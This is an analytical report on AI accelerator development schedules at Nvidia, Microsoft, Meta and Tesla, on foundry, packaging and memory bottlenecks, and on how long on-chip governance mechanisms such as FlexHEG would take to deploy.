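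Parts made outside the foundry can also delay a new rack. Even with working GPUs, switches and processors, Nvidia can be unable to ship Kyber because the yield of one circuit board is too low. Engineers can test the boards and cooling separately, but some faults appear only when a complete rack runs at full power, which requires nearly final versions of all its parts. A late change to the chip package may then force changes to the boards, connectors and cooling.

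Deployment also depends on the customer's building. Lockwood describes the 2025 Kyber prototype as a 600-kilowatt rack with a second rack beside it for power and cooling, while Blackwell racks draw up to about 120 kilowatts. A data centre built for Oberon cannot house Kyber without changes, and the operator has to settle the electrical and cooling plans well before the hardware arrives. On the November call, Nvidia said it considers whether customers' sites are ready when it allocates supply.

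Nvidia could therefore release Rubin Ultra on time in 2027 by putting it in Oberon racks. But if SemiAnalysis is right, customers who had planned to run their models across 144 GPUs in a single rack would have to wait until 2028.

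## Microsoft's Maia and Meta's MTIA against a yearly rival

Microsoft and Meta buy Nvidia's GPUs in large numbers and also design their own accelerators. Their chips are worth installing only if they can compete with what Nvidia is selling when they arrive, which may be a generation newer than what it sold when design began. Microsoft's second chip came about two years after its first, later than planned. Meta plans to release a chip about every six months by reusing parts of earlier ones.

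### Maia 200 and the slip of 2025

Microsoft announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in late 2023, well before deploying it. Its next chip, code-named Braga, was due to enter mass production in 2025. In June of that year, The Star's *Microsoft's next-gen AI chip production delayed to 2026, The Information reports* (2025) described a delay of at least six months, which moved mass production into 2026. The Information's report cited three people involved in the project and said the chip would fall well short of Nvidia's Blackwell.

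Chougule's *Microsoft’s Next-Gen AI Chip Faces Production Delay Until 2026* identifies Braga as Maia 200. GuruFocus' *Microsoft Recalibrates Its AI Chip Roadmap* treats them as two chips, with Braga following Maia 200. Chougule is probably right, because the internal roadmap in The Decoder's *Microsoft’s Braga AI chip faces six-month delay, trails Nvidia’s Blackwell* goes straight from Maia 100 to Braga. Chougule and GuruFocus both report that Maia 200 moved from 2025 to 2026.

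One cause was that OpenAI, whose models Microsoft runs, asked for new features late in development, which made the chip unstable in simulation, according to TechSpot. The project was also short of staff, and some teams lost up to 20% of their members under pressure to meet deadlines. These problems would have made each other worse, because the people who left took with them their knowledge of what a late change might break. The Decoder adds that managers froze the design despite internal concerns. Both reports rely on The Information's unnamed sources, but such causes are common in chip projects.

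According to GuruFocus, Braga's design was finished in June 2025, six months late. On 26 January 2026, Microsoft announced that Maia 200 was already running in a data centre near Des Moines, Iowa. If Braga is Maia 200, it went from finished design to deployment in about seven months. The illustrative schedule allows six months for masks, wafers and packaging, then eight for bring-up and installation, so Microsoft would have had to complete those last two steps in one month. Microsoft says it more than halved the usual time from first silicon to first rack, but one month is still hard to believe. Microsoft probably sent a first version to the foundry before June, and the June date refers to a later revision.

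### How far Maia had got by late 2026

By October 2026 Microsoft was deploying Maia 200 in the United States, Europe and Australia, according to Times of Oman's *Microsoft to scale in-house AI chips to multi-gigawatt deployments from 2027* (2026). The chip was serving Microsoft Copilot, and Microsoft expected to add GitHub Copilot and Foundry, its service for businesses building on AI models, by the end of the year. Peddie notes in *Microsoft builds Maia 300 for inference* (2026) that Microsoft has not said what share of its AI work Maia will carry and has named no outside customers.

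Microsoft announced the next chip, Maia 300, on 12 October and plans to start deploying it in production in 2027. TSMC makes the chip's compute dies on a 2-nanometre process. Its HBM4 memory supplies data at 18 terabytes a second, 2.5 times the rate of Maia 200.

The planned numbers have grown quickly. In August, *Microsoft Plans Maia 300 AI Chip Push Against Nvidia* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that Microsoft was seeking TSMC capacity for more than 300,000 of the chips in 2027. Two months later, *Microsoft plans huge deployment of its own AI chips* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reported that the 2027 total could exceed a million.

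A rack of 96 chips draws up to 167 kilowatts, or about 1.7 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, 300,000 chips would need about half a gigawatt and a million would need 1.7 gigawatts. Microsoft also promises "multi-gigawatt deployments" starting in 2027, which would take at least 1.15 million chips. The August figure is the safer guide to 2027 because it describes capacity that Microsoft was trying to reserve, while a figure qualified by "potentially" is not a commitment.

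Maia 300 is also a test of whether Microsoft can release chips more often. In July 2025, GuruFocus reported that the company had delayed two later chips, Braga-R and Clea, to 2028 or beyond and would rely on interim designs. Maia 300 may be one of those designs, though Microsoft has not publicly said so.

### Meta's six-month plan

Meta develops its MTIA chips with Broadcom, and TSMC manufactures them. The first two, MTIA 100 and 200, run the models that rank and recommend content on Meta's platforms. Meta's *Four MTIA Chips in Two Years* (March 2026) reports that the company had deployed hundreds of thousands of MTIA chips and describes four newer generations to be deployed by the end of 2027.

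The table shows how far each company's chips had got, using the latest public account of each.

| Chip | Main work | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Maia 100 | Microsoft's cloud AI services | Released in 2024 |
| Maia 200 | Language model inference | In data centres since January 2026 |
| Maia 300 | Language model inference | Planned for 2027 |
| MTIA 100 and 200 | Recommendation inference | In use |
| MTIA 300 | Recommendation training | In production by March 2026 |
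| MTIA 400 | Recommendation and generative AI | Lab tests finished by March 2026, deployment to follow |
| MTIA 450 (Arke) | Generative AI inference | First samples in September 2026, data centres in first half of 2027 |
| MTIA 500 (Astrid) | Generative AI inference | Design nearly finished in September 2026, data centres by end of 2027 |

Of Meta's four newer chips, only MTIA 300 has clearly entered service. In July, Stanciuc (2026), in *Meta to put its own AI chip into production in September*, relayed a Reuters report that Meta would start producing an MTIA chip in September. If the chip was MTIA 450, "production" meant a very early stage, because Meta received its first 12 samples of that chip on 1 September, according to 杨's *Meta自研AI芯片明年上半年部署，旨在降低成本，减少对英伟达依赖* on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

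Engineers ran one of Meta's own models on the first day of bring-up, and the chip's measured performance was within 2 to 3% of the simulation. Yee Jiun Song, a vice-president of engineering at Meta, saw no obvious design flaw but expected months of debugging and optimisation.

In March, Meta scheduled mass deployment of MTIA 450 for early 2027. By September it said only that the chip would start entering data centres in the first half of 2027. The illustrative schedule allows eight months from first samples to first deployment, which would be May 2027, and four more to full volume. The September plan is therefore realistic, but the March one now looks too early. Song expected the MTIA 500 design to be finished in about mid-October. Fourteen months from then is December 2027, which matches Meta's date but leaves no time for a respin.

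In announcing the strategy, Meta (2026) said that it can release a chip every six months or less, while the industry typically takes one to two years. In mid-March, xpu.pub (2026) reported that MTIA 300 had recently entered production. If that happened in February 2026 and MTIA 500 arrives in December 2027, the four chips will be a little over seven months apart on average. That is slower than Meta's stated pace but faster than Nvidia's yearly releases.

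### What reuse shortens

From MTIA 300 onwards, Meta builds each accelerator from chiplets, small dies in one package that each do part of the work. MTIA 300 has one compute chiplet and two network chiplets. Each network chiplet contains six 800-gigabit controllers, so the accelerator needs no separate network cards (Meta, 2026). MTIA 400 has two compute chiplets. MTIA 500 has four smaller compute chiplets and another chiplet that connects it to the host processor.

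Meta can upgrade one chiplet without redesigning the rest. If it keeps the network chiplet, for example, it does not have to design, verify or lay out that part again, and the foundry can reuse the existing masks. Meta says this lets it improve its chips in months rather than years.

MTIA 400, 450 and 500 also share a chassis, rack and network. This should shorten installation, as reusing the Oberon rack did for Nvidia's Rubin. Meta offers a cooling system for MTIA 400 that works in older data centres without a supply of chilled liquid. Developers write models in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework that began at Meta, and can run them on both GPUs and MTIA without rewriting them.

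But Meta keeps changing the compute chiplet, the most important part of the chip. Compared with MTIA 400, MTIA 450 does 75% more 4-bit arithmetic and has new circuits to speed up attention, the operation in which a Transformer compares different parts of its input. A new compute chiplet still needs about six months between tape-out and first samples, even if the rest of the package stays the same. Meta says chips often reach production two years after designers project what work they will do. If each chip took two years and Meta released one every six months, it would have four projects under way at once.

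As at Nvidia, engineers then have little time to learn from one chip before they finish the next. Meta received its first MTIA 450 samples about six weeks before it was due to finish designing MTIA 500. If debugging in December uncovers a fault that both chips share, Meta may have to respin both. Reusing a chiplet carries the same risk, because any flaw in it will be in every generation that uses it.

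Frequent chip releases make it easier to refuse late changes. When OpenAI asked for new features in Braga, Microsoft could disrupt the design or make OpenAI wait for the next chip, perhaps two years away. Meta could defer a similar request to a chip due six or seven months later.

### What a delay costs

A late chip performs as well as it would have on time, but its rival has improved. If the rival's performance grows by a factor of g each year, then a chip that arrives d years late has this relative performance:

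R = R₀ / gᵈ

R₀ is the chip's performance divided by that of the rival it would have competed with if it had arrived on time. An R₀ of 1 means the two chips perform equally.

Test results for Nvidia's last two architectures give a value for g. Shan and colleagues put the performance per megawatt of Nvidia's Rubin racks at 5.4 times that of the first Blackwell racks. They compared July 2026 results for Rubin with 2025 results for Blackwell, so that the software for both was at a similar early stage. The two architectures reached volume 21 months apart, so the yearly improvement, g, is 5.4 to the power 12/21, or about 2.6.

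| Delay | Rival's improvement (gᵈ) | Relative performance if R₀ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.27 | 79% |
| 6 months | 1.61 | 62% |
| 8 months | 1.89 | 53% |
| 12 months | 2.60 | 38% |
| 24 months | 6.76 | 15% |

If Nvidia improved at this rate during Microsoft's delay of at least six months, the delay reduced Maia 200's performance relative to Nvidia's chips by more than a third. An eight-month respin would have reduced it by almost half.

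Nvidia's chips improve in steps, so the effect of a particular delay depends on when it falls. A chip whose delay falls between two Nvidia launches may lose very little, while one that slips past Rubin's arrival could lose most of the 5.4 at once. The formula averages over many possible dates. The 2.6 is also uncertain because it comes from a single change of architecture, and the Rubin results came from engineering samples.

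### When a slower chip is still worth installing

A company can accept lower performance if the chip is cheap enough. Let c be the total cost of running a megawatt of custom chips divided by the cost for a megawatt of the rival's. The custom chip does each unit of work more cheaply when c is less than R. After a six-month delay, a chip that would have matched Nvidia's has an R of 0.62, so a megawatt of it must cost less than 62% as much to run as a megawatt of Nvidia's.

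Electricity and the building cost about the same for either chip, so the whole saving must come from the hardware. If hardware makes up three-quarters of the cost of a megawatt of Nvidia systems, the custom hardware must cost less than 49% of Nvidia's price, since (0.62 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.49. This is possible but difficult. At a gross margin of 75%, roughly Nvidia's in mid-2024, hardware that sells for $100 costs $25 to make. A design partner with a 50% margin would charge $50 for equivalent hardware, so a six-month delay would erase the price advantage. The company must also recover its design costs, which for a $400 million project add about $1,300 per chip over 300,000 chips, or $400 over a million.

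A better fit to the workload raises R₀, which can also offset a delay. Microsoft expects Maia 300 to produce 40% more tokens per megawatt than "leading GPU-based systems". At equal cost, a chip with an R₀ of 1.4 would lose its lead after about four months of delay. If it also cost 30% less, it would remain the cheaper choice until the delay reached almost nine months.

Microsoft has not named the GPUs in its comparison. If it used the first Blackwell racks, Rubin would already deliver almost four times as much work per megawatt as Maia 300. If it used Rubin, Maia 300 could have a real lead in 2027. Microsoft also says that Maia 200 delivers up to 1.7 times more tokens per watt in Teams and Copilot, and that Maia 300 has more than 2.5 times the performance per watt of Maia 200. If the 1.7 figure compares Maia 200 with GPUs, Maia 300 would be about 4.3 times as efficient as those GPUs. A chip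 that Maia 300 beats by only 40% would be about three times as efficient as them, so Microsoft was probably comparing Maia 300 with newer GPUs, possibly Rubin. But this is weak evidence, because the figures come from different workloads. InfoQ's *Microsoft Commits Maia to Multi-Gigawatt Inference, and Its Efficiency Metric Draws Questions* (2026) reports that practitioners have also questioned the tokens-per-watt claim.

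The calculation changes if electricity is scarce, as Shan and colleagues say it is for OpenAI. A slow chip then takes up power that a faster one could have used. Let v be the value of the work from a megawatt of the rival's systems, divided by what those systems cost. The custom chip is the better choice only if:

c < 1 − v(1 − R)

When v is 1, this is the same rule as before. When the work is worth twice its cost and R is 0.62, the limit falls to 24%. Electricity and the building account for 25% in this example, so the company should not install the slower chips even if they were free.

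That assumes the company can buy as many of the rival's chips as it wants. If Nvidia is sold out, the alternative to the slower custom chip is an empty data center, so the custom chip is worth installing as long as its work is worth more than it costs. This is a strong argument for custom chips while Rubin is in short supply, but it is weakened by their need for many of the same scarce inputs, including TSMC's wafers and HBM.

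Meta has already dropped one chip, Olympus, partly because of cost. Olympus was planned for 2028 or 2029 and would have handled both training and inference. According to 杨, Song told reporters that paying about 30% more for a chip that does both would be "completely unacceptable" at a scale of several gigawatts. By the formula, a 30% rise in total cost does as much harm as a delay of about three months.

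### Whether the two programmes have got off the ground

In August 2026, Shan and colleagues wrote that Meta's and Microsoft's programmes were "not getting off the ground", and took this as evidence that low cost is not enough to make a custom chip succeed.

SemiAnalysis's statement is literally wrong, since Meta had deployed hundreds of thousands of chips by March. But those chips mostly run recommendation models, and SemiAnalysis was writing about chips for large language models. Meta had tested its early chips on large language models, but MTIA 450, its first chip designed mainly for generative AI inference, had not yet reached the laboratory. The criticism was therefore largely fair to Meta. It was less fair to Microsoft, which had had Maia 200 in a data centre since January. Microsoft has not given numbers, however, so the size of that deployment is hard to judge.

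The companies' cost claims mostly compare their chips with older Nvidia products. In January, Microsoft said Maia 200 offered 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware in its fleet, but Nvidia did not begin shipping Rubin until August. Song said in September that Meta's chips run AI models more efficiently than the products Nvidia was then shipping, but those were still mostly Blackwell, and MTIA 450 will have to compete with Rubin. One bank has estimated that MTIA could save Meta $8.5 billion in 2027 (Duprey, 2026, *Meta Can Save $8.5 Billion in 2027*), though Meta would have to deploy its new chips on time to save close to that much.

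Meta has committed to deploying more than a gigawatt of its own chips in the 12 months from September 2026. The News International's *Meta to deploy custom Arke and Astrid AI chips in 2027* (2026) puts the company's overall target at 14 gigawatts of computing capacity by 2027, so those chips would provide roughly 7% of it. Even if MTIA stays on schedule, Meta will depend mainly on other companies' chips. A gigawatt of language-model inference would still be a substantial programme, as would 300,000 Maia 300 chips at Microsoft.

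## Tesla's AI5 between tape-out and volume production

Tesla finished the first layout of its AI5 chip in April 2026 but does not expect volume production until about mid-2027. Its cars may not get the chip in large numbers until 2028. Microsoft's chips need some of the same scarce wafers as AI5.

AI5 runs neural networks in cars and humanoid robots. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, says it has about ten times the computing power of AI4, the chip in Tesla's current cars. He also says it is half the size of the largest dies from Nvidia and AMD, according to the market research firm TrendForce. Tesla is the chip's only customer, so the designers could drop parts of AI4 that it no longer needed, such as an older graphics processor. Tesla has since renamed the chip SI5, according to Tom's Hardware's *Tesla unveils AI accelerator roadmap, adopts new 'SI' branding*, but most coverage still uses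 the old name.

### Targets and milestones

By July 2025, AI5 had already slipped by a year, according to SemiWiki, a site about the chip industry. TrendForce's *Musk Signals Tesla AI5 Mass Production Delay to 2027* (2025) covers the next schedule revision, in November 2025. 황 (2026), in *테슬라, AI5 칩 내년 중반 양산⋯삼성 파운드리 반등 기대감*, and 胡 (2026), in *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表*, report the two later targets from Tesla's earnings calls.

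| Date of the target | What Tesla expected |
|---|---|
| Before July 2025 | AI5 at the very end of 2025 or in early 2026 |
| July 2025 | AI5 at the end of 2026 |
| November 2025 | Samples and a few units in 2026, high volume in 2027 |
| July 2026 | High-volume production from about mid-2027 |
| October 2026 | AI5 in Optimus, Tesla's humanoid robot, from about April 2027 |

Electrek's *Elon Musk says Tesla ‘almost done’ with AI5 design* (2026) points out that Musk called the design finished in July 2025 but "almost done" in January 2026. In July, Musk may have meant that the architecture or the RTL was complete, since engineers can finish both long before the layout. *Elon Musk aims for record maximum usable compute per wafer* (Liang, 2026) dates the announcement of the final design to April 2026, and a call transcript from Equibles includes congratulations to the chip team on the tape-out.

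That tape-out was evidently at TSMC. On 13 July, *Tesla AI5 chip reportedly completes tape-out for Samsung's Texas fab* (Wang, 2026) reported a separate one at Samsung. *Tesla's AI5 with 2nm-class node tapes out at Samsung Foundry* (Shilov, 2026) places the Samsung tape-out several months after TSMC's.

| Milestone | Date | Months from TSMC tape-out | Months from Samsung tape-out |
|---|---|---|---|
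| Tape-out at TSMC | April 2026 | 0 | |
| Tape-out at Samsung (reported) | July 2026 | 3 | 0 |
| First use in Optimus (planned) | April 2027 | 12 | 9 |
| Volume production (planned) | Mid-2027 | 14 | 11 |
| Large-scale use in cars (reported) | 2028 | 21 or more | 18 or more |

In the illustrative schedule, the first production chips arrive 13 months after tape-out, and production reaches full volume at 18 months. The TSMC version would reach those points in May and October 2027, and the Samsung version in August 2027 and January 2028. Mid-2027 is therefore a realistic start for volume production at TSMC but too early for full volume. A respin would delay all of these dates.

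### Where the 2028 date comes from

*Tesla's AI5 Chip Goes to TSMC Affiliate GUC* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the 2028 date for AI5 in cars to the Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, whose report TrendForce cited on 27 November. Tesla has not given that date itself. The newspaper's unnamed supply-chain sources said that Global Unichip (GUC), the Taiwanese design company working on the TSMC version, would not have enough wafers for all its customers in 2027.

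A day later, *特斯拉AI5芯片难在明年量产？* (财联社, a Chinese financial news agency, 2026) went further and reported that AI5 was unlikely to reach volume production in 2027 at all. The article does not name the newspaper but gives the same explanation, so it probably retells the newspaper's report rather than independently confirming it. It also reports that GUC has some wafers for AI5 and that the chips will go to Optimus first, which fits the narrower claim about cars better than the claim that AI5 will miss volume production altogether in 2027. Tesla and GUC have not responded.

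A shortage may not be the only reason cars have to wait. Faisal notes that Musk had already told investors in April that Optimus and Tesla's AI training clusters would get AI5 first. In November Musk added that AI4 was good enough for the cars.

### One design, two layouts

TSMC will make AI5 on a 3-nanometre process and Samsung on a 2-nanometre one. Both versions can start from the same RTL, but they can't share a layout because each foundry has its own transistors, ready-made logic cells and design rules. The gate in TSMC's 3-nanometre transistors wraps around three sides of a silicon fin, while the gate in Samsung's 2-nanometre transistors completely surrounds thin sheets of silicon.

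Engineers therefore have to repeat synthesis, placement, routing and signoff for the second foundry. Circuits such as memory interfaces may need to be redesigned because they depend on how individual transistors behave. Tesla then needs two tape-outs and two mask sets, and has to bring up and qualify two kinds of chip. Musk expects the versions to differ slightly but run the same AI software identically, which Tesla will have to check on both.

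The second foundry gives Tesla more wafers if TSMC has too few, and some protection if one foundry's yield is poor. Jin (2026), in *Новейшие чипы Tesla, которые должны превзойти все ожидания, выпускаются Samsung и TSMC*, expects the TSMC version to appear before Samsung's, so the second foundry does not bring the first chips any sooner. GUC uses only TSMC, so a different team must have prepared the Samsung layout and could have worked in parallel. The extra work therefore need not have delayed the TSMC version much.

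Masks and wafers take about five months to make at normal speed, so Samsung's version probably taped out before Tesla had any TSMC silicon to test. If the TSMC chips have a logic error, the Samsung version very likely has it too, and Tesla may need to respin both.

Samsung's factory in Taylor, Texas, is also new. In late 2025, Samsung planned to open it in the third quarter of 2026. Musk has called its equipment "slightly more advanced" than TSMC's, according to Outlook Business' *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Confirms AI5 Chip Design Nears Completion*. But a new fab with a new process can take a long time to reach a good yield, so the second source is more useful as insurance for 2028 than for guaranteeing volume in mid-2027.

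### Why a finished design can wait for wafers

Foundry customers reserve monthly wafer capacity, often long before their designs are ready. A company with a finished layout but no reservation has to wait until capacity is available.

Manufacturing capacity at 3 nanometres is scarce. *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) estimates that AI hardware will take just under 60% of TSMC's 3-nanometre output in 2026 and 86% in 2027, when OpenAI also plans to ramp up Jalapeño. TechInsights' *Industry Performance (TCI Graphics)* (2026) reported that the capacity was fully booked through 2027 and that some large customers were considering Samsung and Intel instead.

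TSMC and GUC together decide how many of TSMC's wafers Tesla gets. TSMC allocates capacity to GUC based on its credit, prepayments and finances, according to 财联社. TSMC owns 34.84% of GUC but reportedly gives it no preference. GUC then divides its wafers among its customers. It favours Google and Microsoft because cloud companies' orders are steadier and bring higher margins. GUC's allocation for 2027 has grown but still falls short of what its customers want.

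Tesla's needs are small by TSMC's standards. About 130 dies of half the maximum size fit on a wafer. At an assumed yield of 60%, each wafer gives about 78 good chips, so 300,000 chips would take about 3,800 wafers. Chiam and colleagues expected smartphones to use 437,000 3-nanometre wafers in 2026, more than a hundred times as many. TSMC could easily make enough AI5 chips if it and GUC prioritized them.

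The number of wafers Tesla reserves per month determines how long the ramp takes. At 1,000 wafers a month, Tesla would get its 300,000 chips from about four months of output. At 250 a month, it would need more than 15 months. The first chips would arrive on the same day either way, so Tesla could truthfully announce that production had begun before it had chips for most of its cars.

TSMC can't quickly add enough capacity to end the shortage. Chiam and colleagues explain that it lacks cleanroom space and won't meet demand until about March 2028. TweakTown's *TSMC can't keep up with AI chip demand* reports that C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, expects a fab to take two to three years to build and another one or two to expand production. TSMC plans to start volume production at a new fab in Tainan in the first half of 2027, at a second fab in Arizona in the second half, and at one in Kumamoto,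 Japan, by 2028. Musk has said that TSMC will make AI5 in Arizona. If he means the second fab, Tesla would need wafers from Taiwan to meet its mid-2027 target.

Tesla is also building its own fab in Austin, a project it describes as "still in its early stages" (EVWire, *Tesla Q2 2026 earnings results*). By Wei's figures, a fab begun in 2026 would reach large volumes between 2029 and 2031, too late to help with AI5's ramp.

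### Packaging and memory for data-centre chips

A large data-centre accelerator generally needs wafers, CoWoS packaging and HBM, and whichever is scarcest limits output. Car chips usually don't need CoWoS or HBM.

Analysts disagree about whether packaging or wafer supply is the tighter constraint. TweakTown calls packaging significantly tighter. Chiam and colleagues thought in March that the packaging shortage was easing, because TSMC can pass work to packaging companies such as ASE and Amkor, and Intel offers an alternative that some Google and Amazon chips use. SemiMedia's *AI demand keeps 3nm and CoWoS capacity tight through 2027* (2026), which covers TrendForce research from May, lists both as key bottlenecks. Wafers are probably the harder problem, since a company can move packaging to another supplier more easily than it can redo a chip's layout for another foundry. A company that had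 reserved neither by late 2026 probably can't count on large quantities before 2028.

HBM could become the main limit as wafers become easier to get. It takes about three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary memory, and HBM4 takes nearly four times as much. Accelerators are also using more of it. Nvidia's Rubin has 50% more than the original Blackwell. Ordinary memory has become so profitable that suppliers have had little reason to switch more production to HBM. Chiam and colleagues expect that buyers will have to pay more for HBM in 2027 to get suppliers to switch.

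This shortage can also affect chips that don't use HBM, because HBM production uses wafers that could otherwise go to ordinary memory. Tesla has reportedly cut the memory planned for AI4.5, an interim computer for its cars, from 32 to 24 gigabytes because of rising costs.

### Qualifying a chip for cars

AI5's wait for wafers is relevant to any custom accelerator, but its path into cars is less relevant to accelerators built for data centres. A chip that helps drive a car has to survive years of heat, cold and vibration, and its failure can endanger people. A data-centre chip works in a cooled building, where technicians can replace it if it fails and software can restart the job elsewhere.

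Carmakers commonly rely on AEC-Q100, a standard whose tests include 1,000 hours of operation at high temperature on chips from three production lots. This test takes only about five weeks longer than the ordinary one, but collecting three lots, testing the chip in vehicles and showing that the car responds safely to a failure can add much more time. Tesla has not published its plan for AI5, so the total is unknown.

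A car programme also needs many more chips before it can start. A cloud company can use a single rack, but Tesla wanted several hundred thousand AI5 units before switching car production to the new chip. Optimus can begin with far fewer. In October Musk said the robot's production line would need at least another year to reach 20,000 a week, and he expected sales outside Tesla to begin around the end of 2027. Chips for Tesla's training clusters would need only data-centre qualification.

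### A nine-month design cycle

In January 2026 Musk set a goal of a nine-month design cycle for AI6 and its successors, which Electrek called unheard of for a major new architecture. OpenAI has since reported taking nine months from initial design to tape-out for Jalapeño, so the goal is no longer implausible if Musk means the same interval.

Faster design brings volume forward only if enough wafers are available earlier too. In the illustrative schedule, production wafers enter the fab eight months after tape-out, when bring-up ends, and the packaged chips arrive five months later. If T is the tape-out date and W is the date when enough wafers become available, the first chips in volume arrive at:

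V = max(T + 8 months, W) + 5 months

The table applies this formula to AI5's actual TSMC tape-out date and to a hypothetical date seven months earlier. Seven months is the difference between Musk's nine-month goal and the 16 months in the illustrative schedule.

| Tape-out | Wafers available on time | Enough wafers only from January 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 (actual) | May 2027 | June 2028 |
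| September 2025 | October 2026 | June 2028 |

January 2028 is an assumption based on the report about cars, and the small lots for Optimus could come much sooner. But if Tesla has to wait until then for large quantities, shortening the design phase by seven months would not make them available earlier. It would give engineers more time to test the chip, or to do a respin without delaying the ramp.

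In November 2025, Musk was targeting volume production of AI6 in mid-2028, a year after AI5. If AI6 tapes out in January 2027, nine months after AI5, it would reach full volume in July 2028 on the illustrative schedule. So the faster cycle would let Tesla meet its existing target, but not beat it. If both foundries made every new chip, Tesla would also have a tape-out every four and a half months on average, and each would need its own masks, bring-up and qualification.

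## Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees and the time to replace older chips

Tesla can use AI5 as soon as it has enough chips for its own products. But some proposed chip features do little good until most of the world's AI accelerators have them. These include many on-chip governance mechanisms, which let someone verify or limit where or how a chip is used. For example, a developer could evade an international limit on the size of training runs by using older chips that lack the feature. Governments that want such a feature have to allow time to get it into new chips, and then more time for the older chips to lose their importance.

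One of the most ambitious proposals is for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, August 2024) described an early version. Petrie and Aarne developed it further in April 2025 in three reports for ARIA, a British government research agency.

### What FlexHEG would add to an accelerator

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) would let AI developers prove that they are following agreed rules without revealing how their models work. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes two main parts. A guarantee processor monitors the accelerator, checks its work against the rules and signs a certificate if the work complies. It could also block work that breaks the rules. A secure enclosure around the hardware protects it from tampering.

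If the goal is only to check what a chip has already done, a tamper-evident enclosure may be enough, because inspectors can see whether someone has opened it. Enforcing rules on future use requires an enclosure that disables the chip before an attacker can bypass them. In one design, sensors monitor a conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls. If someone cuts the mesh, capacitors discharge into the chip and destroy it. Petrie and Aarne think governments could probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per chip is hard to estimate.

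The guarantees are flexible because the guarantee processor runs ordinary code, so the parties to an agreement can change the rules without changing the hardware. The processor accepts an update only if enough of those parties have signed it.

One possible rule would cap the number of arithmetic operations in a training run. A large run uses many thousands of chips, so each guarantee processor would keep a list with a separate count for every chip that had contributed to its data, and send the list along with any data it passed on. Separate counts prevent the same operations from being counted twice. Suppose chip A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends it back. If A added B's running total of 3,000 to its own 2,000, it would record 5,000 operations instead of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small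 compared with the data that such chips exchange.

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for a guarantee processor that outsiders could develop. The card already handles data passing between servers, and some operators replace Nvidia's card with their own. Encryption there also takes little computing power. They roughly estimate that encrypting an H100 GPU's traffic to the wider network would take about 0.5% of the chip's computing power, compared with 11% for its traffic to HBM.

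### Four routes to deployment

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding these functions. The quicker ones depend more on security features that chips already have.

| Route | What changes | Time to deploy | Works on existing chips | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Built in | The chip or its circuit board | 1 to 4 years to change new designs, then the time to replace older chips | No | Potentially the best, with the most direct access to data |
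| Retrofit | An added device or a replacement part, such as a network card | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Yes | Good with an enclosure, but attackers can detach it more easily |
| Firmware | The low-level code that runs on the chip's own components | 2 to 4 years if integration is easy | Yes | Limited against physical attack |
| Software | Programs on the processors that manage the accelerators | Soonest | Some | Can verify work but can't stop an owner from running other software |

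Software can use a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that signs a record of what it has run. Companies such as EQTY Lab were already developing such records in 2025, but Nvidia's trusted execution environment then covered only one server, and Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Petrie and Aarne think this level of security may be enough for domestic regulation, because a company would struggle to hide a major effort to defeat it. A government that controls its own data centres could hide such an effort more easily.

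Firmware is harder to replace because many chips only run code signed by the manufacturer. An attacker with physical access to the chip can sometimes bypass this protection by disturbing the chip's voltage while it checks the signature. The signature requirement also means that outsiders must rely on the company that designed the component to provide the update.

A retrofit depends more on the data centre's owner than on the chip designer. Large cloud companies have their own network hardware, and replacing it would be expensive. The retrofit's enclosure must let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single GPU. Engineers could finish an enclosure for a whole tray or rack sooner than one for each chip, but then a single failed accelerator could force someone to open it. Spare accelerators would reduce this problem in Nvidia's NVL72 racks, but would help less with Google's TPUs because their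 grid-like network makes it harder to route around a failed chip.

The guarantee processor could be built into the hardware as a block on the main die, a separate chiplet or a part on the circuit board. An attacker would find it very hard to alter signals that never leave the die. But a new die has to go through every stage from architecture definition to ramp, and it can't add the guarantees to accelerators already in use.

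### How the estimate reaches 3.7 to 7.9 years

Petrie and Aarne add together the time needed to change the chip designs and the time until older chips are no longer useful for building the most advanced models.

| | Shortest | Longest |
|---|---|---|
| Change all leading accelerator designs | 1 year | 4 years |
| Older chips stop being useful at the frontier | 2.7 years | 3.9 years |
| **Total** | **3.7 years** | **7.9 years** |
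| **End date if work began in December 2026** | **August 2030** | **October 2034** |

Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that the estimate of 1 to 4 years for design changes is a rough guess. They rely on unnamed sources who say a major architectural change at Nvidia takes three years from design to rollout. That is close to the 32 months from first hires to first deployment in the illustrative schedule.

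One year is too short to change the main die and deploy the new chip. Even if the layout were already finished, the illustrative schedule has 14 months between tape-out and first deployment. A year is more plausible for adding a new part to the circuit board, especially if an existing security chip needs little modification.

Nvidia's roadmap suggests that a change to the die would take three or four years. If its next architecture, Feynman, reaches full volume in late 2028, its RTL and verification would end in about December 2026 under the illustrative schedule, which is too late to add a major new block without a delay. Nvidia would probably have to wait for a revision in 2029 or a new architecture in 2030. Because the estimate covers all leading designs, this part is finished only when the slowest company has made the change.

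The figure of 2.7 to 3.9 years for replacement has better support. It comes from data on Nvidia chips compiled by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch found that the total computing power of these chips had grown by about 2.3 times a year since 2019, and that a generation tends to fall below half of the total about four years after its introduction. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* (2025) describes the same trend, with new flagship chips making up most of the total within three years of their release. Petrie and Aarne instead measure the time from the launch of a new generation until the old one no longer matters at the frontier, which is a stricter test than falling below half.

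According to Epoch's quarterly figures, Nvidia's Volta architecture provided 93% of the computing power of all the company's AI chips when its successor, Ampere, appeared in the second quarter of 2020. Volta's share fell to 11% after 2.75 years and 4% after 3.75 years. The estimate therefore implies that older chips stop mattering when they provide between 4% and 11% of the total.

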